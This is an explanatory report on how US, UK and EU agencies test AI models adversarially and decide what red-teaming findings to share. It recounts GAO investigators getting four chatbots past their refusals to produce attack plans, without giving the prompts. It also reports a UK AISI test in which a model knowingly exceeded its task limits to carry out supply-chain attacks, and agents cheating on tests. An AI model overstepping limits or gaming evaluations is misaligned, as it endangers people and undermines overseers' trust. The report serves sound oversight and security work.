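# How Government Agencies Share AI Red-Teaming Methods and Results

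## What is AI red-teaming, and which government bodies do it?

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as someone who wants to attack or misuse it. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A tester might try to persuade a chatbot to answer requests it normally refuses, trick it into leaking private data, or measure how much it could help a criminal who had bypassed its safeguards. AI companies red-team their own products. Government bodies have done it since 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an institute for testing advanced models. The institutes mostly test private companies' models, often before release.

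These testers' findings are useful to many people outside the test, but they can also do harm. An account of how someone broke a model's protections helps engineers repair them, but it also helps others break them. So every government that tests models has to decide whom to tell, and how much.

Most people in the field use "red-teaming" for both third-party evaluations of a model and a company's attacks on its own model. *AI Red Teaming* defines the term more narrowly, as third-party evaluation. Spring and Bawa, who wrote the paper, are officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and government offices defend their computers.

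### Capability findings and safeguard findings

A capability finding is a result about what a model can do. For example, testers might ask a model to break into a ten-computer practice network built for students, and find that it gets into six of the computers.

A safeguard finding is a result about how well a model's protections hold, including the refusals it learned in training and the filters that scan its questions and answers. Suppose a bookshop runs the same model as a customer assistant and instructs it not to reveal next month's sale prices. If testers get it to reveal the prices in seven of a hundred conversations, they have learned something about its protections but not whether it could break into a computer.

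To judge the danger, an official needs to know both what a model can do and how well its protections work. Weak protections matter little if the model has little ability. A highly capable model with strong protections may be tolerable until someone finds a way around them. For an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the capability finding matters most because users can remove the protections with further training.

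Different results are also useful to different people. A hospital's security staff want to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they can prepare without knowing how anyone got past a particular filter. The company that developed the model needs that detail to fix the filter.

### Why a score needs its method

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so two teams that run the same model under the same settings should get roughly the same score. In early 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, published a draft guide to such tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports NIST's advice that automated benchmarks work best on structured, checkable tasks that stay the same over time, and less well where the situation changes or a human takes part. An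 attack is one such changing situation, because the attacker watches what fails and tries something else.

NIST's model-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has built a system that imitates an attacker who adapts. It uses an evolutionary search, which keeps the most promising attempts, varies them and tries again, and it measures how much searching it takes to break each model. NIST (2026) reported in slides from March that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. This is to be expected, since a developer can prepare a model for a published list of attacks.

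Two red teams can honestly test the same model and reach different conclusions just because one had more time. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 1% chance of working. A team that tries the attack ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success and reporting that the model resisted it. A team that tries it three hundred times has about a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

Red-teaming results also depend on the testers' skill and access. An experienced tester may find problems in an afternoon that a novice would miss in a month. Testers given a version without its filters learn how the underlying model behaves, while testers using the public version learn what an ordinary customer would encounter. Either group might publish its number as "the" result for that model.

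Test scores can also make an AI system look better than it is. CAISI has studied how AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, try to cheat on standard tests. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how people evaluate agents, described a milder case to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a marker who checks only the booking would miss.

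Spring and Bawa think people make too much of AI's unpredictability, because ordinary software misbehaves at random too. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s because of a fault in the order in which its operations ran. Engineers find such faults hard to reproduce, so repeated trials are nothing new, and AI testers can borrow forty years of methods from software testers. This seems right about finding faults but less convincing about repairing them, since a trained model usually has no single faulty line of code to correct.

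Anyone who shares a red-teaming result therefore has to share some of the method, or the recipient cannot tell whether the model is robust or the test was weak. But the method is also the part an attacker would most want.

### The civilian testers

CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the American government's main tester of commercial models. It started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The latest change came from an executive order that has officials write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A bill before Congress would rename it again. Most of its published work uses the name CAISI.

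It tests models' general ability in programming, reasoning and mathematics, their dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and how well AI agents resist hijacking. It also tests Chinese models. According to NIST's slides, its agreements with leading developers give it access to models before and after release, and waive the terms of service so that its staff may attack the models.

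CAISI lacks legal authority. Its mandate relies on voluntary agreements and has it lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The news site Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its findings.

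It is also short of money. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the office into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal.

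CAISI also lacks a settled leader. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November the Associated Press reported that the post still had no permanent holder and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still issues guidance, including a draft on measuring how much help a model gives its users, which NIST has opened for comment until February 2027.

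Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which dropped the name AI Safety Institute in 2025 and moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. It tests whether AI models can help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and it has also studied political persuasion and people's emotional use of chatbots. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. UK AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The figures probably differ because Transformer counts part of a $10 million loan that CAISI received, which brings CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million.

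UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, and the companies whose models matter most to it are American. Still, Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence within its own government than CAISI has within the US government. It also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about which institute finds more, because developers choose what to include in those documents and CAISI's agreements provide for sharing its results with them in confidence.

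### The security agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI unit, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, helped CAISI and CISA write guidance in October on AI agents that break the limits their operators set (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). Under a June 2026 executive order, the NSA and other agencies are building a classified test of models' skill at cyberattacks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

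The NSA has classified knowledge of foreign hackers and staff cleared to use it, but it cannot require companies to hand over their models, because participation under the June order is voluntary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 that would require developers to give the NSA access to models before release, for a 30-day review that could be extended by 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill has gone to two House committees.

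CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, mostly examines AI systems after they are deployed. Its staff scan systems for weaknesses and, at a partner's request, try to break in. Spring and Bawa wrote that partners had begun to ask for such tests on language models. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency for fiscal 2027, some $77 million more than in 2026. The proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration testing, red-teaming and automated assessments. CISA can issue binding security orders to civilian federal agencies but not to AI developers.

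The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, maintains American nuclear weapons and oversees the laboratories that design them. Its specialists can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct, which civilian testers generally cannot do because weapon designs are secret by law. Anthropic began working with the agency in 2024 to test Claude models for nuclear risk. Senators have proposed $54.2 billion for the whole Energy Department for fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*, and model testing can only be a small part of that. The agency has no licensing power over AI companies.

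### Regulators and auditors

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself, and require changes where it finds a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The office has no weapons laboratories or intelligence service, so it depends on what national governments choose to share about some of the most serious questions.

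Auditors check the agencies that test AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has a legal right to agencies' records. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. In July 2026 it reported on the Technology Modernization Fund, which lent CAISI $10 million. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) describes the fund's finances. An auditor judging the quality of CAISI's tests would need both the results and the methods.

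### Why one body needs another's results

Suppose a company gives CAISI an unreleased model, and CAISI's testers get it to answer questions about nuclear weapons that it should refuse. The testers can report that a safeguard failed, but they need a weapons specialist with a clearance to judge whether the answers are correct and whether they go beyond publicly available information. The specialist may have no agreement with the company, and so no access to the model. The NSA may know whether a hostile group is looking for this kind of help. None of the three can stop the release, but the company can, and the Commerce Department sometimes can through export controls.

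In 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it describes as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers.

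One remedy would be to combine access, expertise, secrets and authority in one agency. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. Energy is an obvious candidate because it already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The main drawback would be less openness. As a civilian office, CAISI could share findings with outside researchers, and analysts told Hindustan Times reporters that this would probably end if security agencies took more control. A merger in Washington also wouldn't help agencies in London or Brussels, which would still have to ask for what they need.

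### Three audiences

Other agencies of the same government are the closest audience. They work under the same laws, their staff can hold the same security clearances, and a common superior can, at least in principle, settle disputes between them.

Other governments have their own laws and interests. An ally that wants help against biological weapons may also be a regulator with a grievance against an American company, and CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. If CAISI told the EU AI Office that a model's safeguards had failed, the company might repair them, or the EU might fine the company.

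Agencies can give both of these audiences information through restricted sharing, in which named recipients agree to limits on its use. They cannot set such limits for the public. Publishing a technique reaches researchers who could check a result and customers who might choose a safer product, but it also reaches anyone who wants to repeat the attack, and it cannot be undone.

The developer belongs to none of the three. It owns the model and is often the only party that can fix it, so testers usually report flaws to the developer first.

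## What can one agency tell another about a test?

After testing a model, a red team has a score and knows which protections failed, how they failed, and what it didn't have time to try. It also has the questions, practice networks and software it used. An agency can share any of these separately, and a colleague in another office may need only one.

### Six kinds of information

An agency can share the results of a test, which are findings about capabilities and safeguards. It can also share the technique that produced a result, such as a way of wording a request so that a filter misses it. It can share test materials and software, including questions, answer keys, simulated networks, and the programs that run and mark tests. It can also pass on good practice, meaning lessons about running tests well, and knowledge gaps, meaning things the testers could not measure.

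The time spans in this table are rough judgments, and a single leak could do more or less harm than the last column suggests.

| Kind of information | Who can use it | How fast it goes stale | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Officials preparing defenses; anyone deciding whether a model should be released | Months, as newer models overtake it | Usually low, though it may point criminals to the most useful model |
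| Safeguard finding | The developer; organizations that have deployed the model | Weeks or months, since the developer can change the protections at any time | Moderate until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Technique | The developer; other red teams, which can try it on other models | One fix may stop a particular version, but the general approach can last for years | High |
| Test materials and software | Other testers with the staff and computers to run them | When models get nearly everything right, or when the questions leak | Spoils the test; high if the answers contain dangerous knowledge |
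| Good practice | Any tester, including companies and universities | Years | Almost none |
| Knowledge gap | Other testers, and officials who might read too much into a result | When someone fills it | Low, unless it shows attackers what nobody is checking |

If testers have seen a model break into a network, that remains true of that version, but if they have seen it fail, someone with better tools may still succeed. The US and UK institutes saw this in 2024 in their first joint test, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model scored below human experts on biology research questions but beat them in some instances once it had software for analyzing biological data. Testers who hadn't supplied the software would have reported a weaker model, and other agencies would have had no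 reason to doubt them.

New models also make old findings less relevant. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes a UK AISI test of whether OpenAI's models go beyond the limits of their task. The test used simulated systems and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed one, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-5.5 was tested in fewer runs, so its zero is the least certain of the three figures. Still, an agency that relied on the GPT-5.5 result to describe OpenAI's models would have had badly outdated information two models later.

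A safeguard finding can become outdated even sooner, because a developer can change a filter in an afternoon without releasing a new model. Such changes can strengthen or weaken the safeguards. For example, an update that stops a chatbot from refusing harmless questions may also make it easier to talk into answering harmful ones. Whoever receives a safeguard finding therefore needs to know when the test was run and on which version, and should ask the developer whether anything has changed since.

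Attack techniques stay useful longer than the findings they produce. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques. Each company can fix the vulnerabilities found in its own product, but companies build their models in similar ways, so a technique that worked on one model is worth trying on another. Other red teams therefore especially want techniques, and a leaked technique can do more damage than a leaked score.

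A leak of test materials mostly harms the test. Suppose an agency has written two hundred questions on dangerous biology and one of its partners posts them online. Later models may train on them, and the agency won't be able to tell whether a high score reflects skill or memory. It would have to write new questions, which takes specialists' time. A leaked answer key would also be dangerous in itself, because it contains correct answers to questions about dangerous biology. Software for running tests is much easier to share, because it carries neither risk if the agency removes the questions first.

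Good practice is the easiest information about a test for agencies to share. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST red-teaming exercise organized their work using the agency's risk framework. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that some of the framework's categories were too vague to be useful. Knowing which categories were too vague would help any agency planning a similar exercise and would probably be of little use to an attacker.

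Knowledge gaps are easy to leave out, partly because admitting them makes a test look weaker, but they can change what a result means. Suppose an agency tells a partner that it found no serious chemical risk in a model. The partner will probably assume that chemists spent weeks looking for one. If the agency only ran a short automated quiz because its one chemist was on leave, and doesn't add a sentence saying so, the partner may skip a test that it should have run.

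Some results belong to more than one kind. UK AISI's supply-chain result reflects both capability and restraint, since the model had to be skilled enough to complete the attack but was supposed to stay within its task. The testers often saw GPT-6 Astra recognize the limits in its written reasoning and go past them anyway. An official who reads the 29.2% only as a measure of hacking skill would miss the model's failure to stay within its limits, and might underestimate GPT-5.5's skill, since that model could have been able to complete the attack but stayed within its limits.

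### Four levels of detail

An agency that has decided to share something still has to decide how much of it. There are roughly four levels.

A headline is a one-sentence conclusion without the evidence. A scored result with its method adds the numbers and the test conditions, such as the model version, the number of attempts, the time allowed and the testers' access. A reproducible account contains enough detail for another competent team to build its own version of the test and get about the same result. The working materials are the prompts, transcripts, software and answer keys themselves.

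Each of the six kinds can be told at each level. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of information | Headline | Scored result with method | Reproducible account | Working materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | The model can break into simple networks | It got into six of ten computers, on its best of 20 four-hour attempts | The network's design, the model's settings and its tools | The practice network and the logs of every attempt |
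| Safeguard finding | The shop assistant can be talked into revealing secrets | It revealed next month's prices in 7 of 100 conversations | The shop's instructions and the testers' general strategy | The 100 transcripts |
| Technique | Testers have a new way past the filter | It worked in 30% of attempts on three models | A description that a skilled tester could follow | The exact prompts |
| Test materials | The agency has a biology test | It has 200 questions, and specialists get 60% of them right | The topics, the format and the marking rules | The questions and answers |
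| Good practice | Testers who adapt find more than those who use a fixed list | They found twice as many failures in the same time | The procedure they followed | The staff manual and training exercises |
| Knowledge gap | Nobody tested the model in other languages | All 300 attempts were in English | The languages left out, and the reasons | The unfinished tests |

The headline result is the safest part of a test to share, but also the hardest to check. It may be enough for a minister deciding whether to worry, but not for a technical colleague, because results can depend heavily on the method. In UK AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its limits much less often when testers told it explicitly that anything not listed as allowed was out of bounds. A company that already writes its instructions that way has less reason to worry about the 29.2% headline figure than one that doesn't, but neither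 could know this from the figure alone.

In a 2024 report, the US and British institutes gave their findings at two levels of detail. They published numbers for the capability findings, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet completing 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, and named the models they compared it with. For the safeguard tests, FedScoop reported their finding that the model gave "answers that should have been prevented" when testers tried to get around its restrictions, which was consistent with earlier research. This is close to a headline, because a reader could learn that the protections had failed but not how often or against what.

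The danger of sharing more detail rises faster for some kinds of information than for others. The working materials for good practice are a manual that almost anyone could safely read. For techniques, the danger jumps between the scored result and the reproducible account, because someone who knows that a method works 30% of the time still has to find it. Capability findings look safe until the most detailed level, where the logs of a successful break-in record each step that worked. An agency that shares those logs is sharing a technique, however the file is labeled. Agencies that sort their information by kind alone could miss this, and so could an official who approves the release of "test results" without asking whether the transcripts are attached.

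### The GAO's covert tests

In 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, had to make these choices about its own test. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the office how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy. GAO dated its report, *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, October 16 and released it on November 18.

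GAO usually reviews government programs, but its investigators tested private companies' chatbots without the developers' knowledge. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that they posed as ordinary users to find out whether a chatbot would help someone plan a terrorist attack.

According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose four popular American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested each platform once, randomly assigning two to a scenario about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They used the consumer versions available in spring 2026, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

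All four platforms refused some requests, but the investigators got around the refusals. In less than 12 hours of testing on each platform, they obtained information about a target and a method of attack. Three platforms also suggested when to attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

The companies' other protections did little to interrupt the testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that GAO could not determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors. Each of those two companies could probably find out from its own records.

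The investigators put each plan together from the chatbot's answers, outside sources and their own experience. They checked the plans by doing further research, visiting sites and consulting experts. They changed some of the checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction.

GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable", but said that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots had supplied. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity audits, said that a bomb squad commander had reviewed one set of instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. Walsh also said that the two platforms in the explosives scenario did not hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026).

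That seems too strong as a description of the whole plans, and Walsh was probably talking about the device itself. One platform proposed a date to coincide with an event that wasn't scheduled for that day, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that both explosives plans came with an exact date. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that elsewhere the investigators found a map with roads in the wrong places and a plan that overlooked high walls.

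GAO wrote that the details the chatbots gave were not novel and that many of them were on the internet. It was concerned that planning that could have taken weeks or months took only hours, and that the chatbots might raise ideas a basic search would miss.

The evidence for the speed-up is thin because GAO had no comparison group doing the same task with a search engine and no chatbot. The investigators also had professional experience, so they may have needed less time than an ordinary criminal would. The tests do show that the protections failed against determined people with half a day to spend, but not how much the chatbots helped them.

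### The developers' replies

The four companies wrote responses, which GAO printed in the report. All of them said that their products had improved since the tests.

Anthropic accepted the basic point that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It objected that the platforms had faced different scenarios, and that without a comparison GAO could not measure "uplift", or how much a person gains from using the model. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. That fairly describes what GAO set out to do, but is somewhat at odds with its own statement about weeks and hours.

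OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details in the plans came from ChatGPT and which came from the investigators or their research. GAO referred to its methods section for more information and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. The distinction matters to anyone receiving the result because, if most of a plan came from an experienced investigator, the finding is more about what such a person can do with an assistant than about what the assistant knows.

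OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 of the responses through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives, and said the new model refused the requests that had led to three responses OpenAI considered violations of its policies. This is a weak test of the new model because the investigators had adapted each message to the old model's last reply, and a replay can't adapt the messages to the new model's replies.

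Google said GAO had tested earlier models and pointed to its policy against using its products for dangerous activities. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company treats as lower-risk than free or foreign accounts and moderates differently. Other testers could use this detail, because a result from one type of account may not hold for another. A red team that wants to know what a foreign user with a free account would see has to test from that kind of account.

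The replies also show that the same conversations can support two different findings about safeguards. One company discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency. Its representatives said that about a third of them had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something safer than the investigators had asked for. FedScoop does not name the company, but it appears to be OpenAI, based on the number of prompts. If so, and if the three responses that OpenAI criticized were among its 325, the failure rate would be about 1%.

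Walsh answered that the investigators had got the information they wanted, so the safeguards had not worked. Both sides can be right about the figures because they count different things. A company that counts responses finds that the filter nearly always works, while an auditor who counts all the requests toward one goal as a single attempt finds that the attempt succeeded. The auditor's count seems better for judging the danger, because a real attacker can also ask 300 times. The company's count is more useful for finding which answers to fix. An agency that shares a safeguard finding should say what it counted.

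### What GAO published and what it held back

GAO published the names of the four platforms, the two scenarios, the time limit it stayed within, how it chose and assigned the platforms, and its main findings about each plan. It also described the errors it found in its checks and named the general types of technique its investigators used. It labeled the platforms A to D in the detailed findings.

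It held back four things:

- **The prompts and the exact methods of getting past the safeguards.** GAO was concerned that publishing them could help others repeat the tests.
- **The "recipes" for the attacks**, also for safety.
- **Which platform produced which plan.** A reader knows that all four failed, but not which two helped with explosives.
- **One detail about the position of a device**, so that nobody could use the report as a blueprint.

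In terms of the four levels, the public got a scored result and much of its method. The prompts and recipes are working materials, and an outside team can't reproduce the tests without them or a fuller description of the techniques.

Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the research at all, and that staying quiet would have been like burying one's head in the sand. Giving Hassan's committee staff only the main finding would have been safer, but the companies could have dismissed it, and the public would not have learned how the investigators reached their conclusion.

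Hiding the platforms' identities also has a drawback, since a school or business choosing a chatbot might want to know which one failed most easily. The drawback is small in this case because the tests couldn't have answered that question. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, that the results described one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons among the platforms.

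GAO tested each of the four platforms once, and all four failed. It's reasonable to conclude that this kind of attack worked often in spring 2026, but not to say which company was worst. A platform whose protections fail only 5% of the time against a team like GAO's could still fail its one test, so a single failure can't distinguish it from a platform that fails every time. The four results together are more informative. If every platform's protections held half the time, all four would fail together only once in sixteen rounds of testing.

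Random assignment doesn't solve the problem either. It keeps investigators' preferences from deciding which platforms get the harder scenario, but with only two platforms in each group, chance could still put the two weakest together. To rank the platforms fairly, GAO would have needed to test each one many times in both scenarios, with different investigators. At up to 12 hours a test, 20 tests of each platform in each scenario would mean 160 tests and up to 1,920 hours. Expert checks would take more time, and the companies might well have updated their models before the work was finished.

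### Who got more than the public

GAO said it would send copies of the report to several congressional committees, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO does not appear to have announced a fuller version for CAISI, the security agencies or the developers. Walsh explained that the report makes no recommendations to agencies because GAO reviewed private products, so no agency has to write back to GAO about what it has done.

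Some developers had more information than others. Anthropic's October letter thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material and asked for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI was able to replay hundreds of requests, possibly because chatbot companies often keep records of conversations. A company that knows which accounts the investigators used can look up every prompt without GAO sending any. If so, GAO could help a developer a great deal by passing on a list of accounts and dates, which would be of no use to anyone else.

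Other agencies do not have access to the records. An official at CAISI who reads the public report learns that four protections failed in the spring and that four companies say they have since improved them. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making the same point, that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier. To check the improvements with the same approach, CAISI would need GAO's techniques. It could also develop its own, which would take longer but might find weaknesses that GAO's investigators had missed.

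## How do results move between agencies of the same government?

GAO's investigators tested the chatbots by themselves, so officials at other agencies had to learn about the tests from a report. At CAISI, specialists from other agencies can join the tests, so some of the people who need a result have seen how the testers got it.

### From the developer to the testers and back

A CAISI test starts with an agreement between CAISI and a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's directives, and in May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs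 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. A tester measuring a model's knowledge of toxins learns little from a refusal, and getting past the refusals first could use up most of the available time. But if a note about the test leaves out that the safeguards were reduced or removed, an analyst in another department could think that anyone with a subscription can get the same answers.

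Other agencies join in through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI leads. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. The founding members, besides the institute itself, were:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
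- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its members develop new tests together, assess risks and run joint red-teaming exercises. This work covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

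The taskforce lets weapons specialists take part in CAISI's tests. A scientist from an Energy Department laboratory who works alongside CAISI's staff shouldn't need a separate agreement with the company, and CAISI doesn't have to circulate transcripts that may contain weapons information.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A weapons scientist may need this because the questions themselves can reveal secrets. If the scientist asks a model about a particular step in a process, anyone watching can infer that the step matters. But the results of classified testing may also be secret, and the company's engineers may not have the clearances to read them.

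The specialists' comments must then reach the developer. NIST reports that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through TRAINS, and that the agreements are meant to help companies improve their products voluntarily. In 2024 the institute planned to advise OpenAI and Anthropic itself, so a developer probably hears from one office rather than from each agency. This is convenient for the company and may also help with secrecy, because CAISI can tell an engineer that a filter misses a certain kind of request without explaining which part of the answer worried the weapons scientist. Companies have fixed flaws after CAISI's tests.

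The weak point is that another agency learns of a finding only if one of its own people took part or if CAISI passes it on. NIST said evaluators from other agencies "may" participate but did not say how many of the 40-plus evaluations had included any. Officials outside the taskforce also have less to read than before because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer.

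### Sharing methods with the government's buyers

CAISI also helps agencies that only want to buy software. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government. GSA runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try AI tools for chat, programming and summarizing documents. CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies work out how to test the performance and security of these tools in everyday use, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). CAISI will also choose and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

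Most of what CAISI shares with other agencies is good practice, such as guidelines for assessing a model before adopting it and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. A benefits office that wants a model to summarize letters needs a sound way to check the summaries against the letters, not the model's score on a chemistry test.

It's less clear whether GSA would hear what a national security test found about a model's safeguards. Suppose TRAINS evaluators find an easy way around the protections of a model that is also on USAi. A one-sentence warning that left out the technique would be enough for GSA to limit what the model can access, and would give an attacker little help.

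### What Executive Order 14409 set up

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another route for test results, limited to cyberattacks. The order doesn't mention CAISI. CBS News reported that Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

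Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director (the president's main adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

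The Commerce Department isn't on that list, although the agencies had to consult it, through NIST's director, when they designed the process. The department with the most experience testing commercial models therefore has no guaranteed say in deciding which models are dangerous enough to count.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to security firms on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, agencies could have it from the start of September.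 The company could also offer less time, such as a week.

The order is more specific about protecting the company's model than about sharing the results. Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order tells the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", with no matching instruction about other parts of the government. The agencies that build or advise on the test will presumably see the scores, but the Department of Transportation, for example, would have to ask whether a new model could break into rail signaling systems.

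Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

Section 2(d) covers a different kind of information, about software flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, checks whether reported flaws are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the fixes.

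### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies met their August 1 deadline for the framework. It consists of voluntary tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

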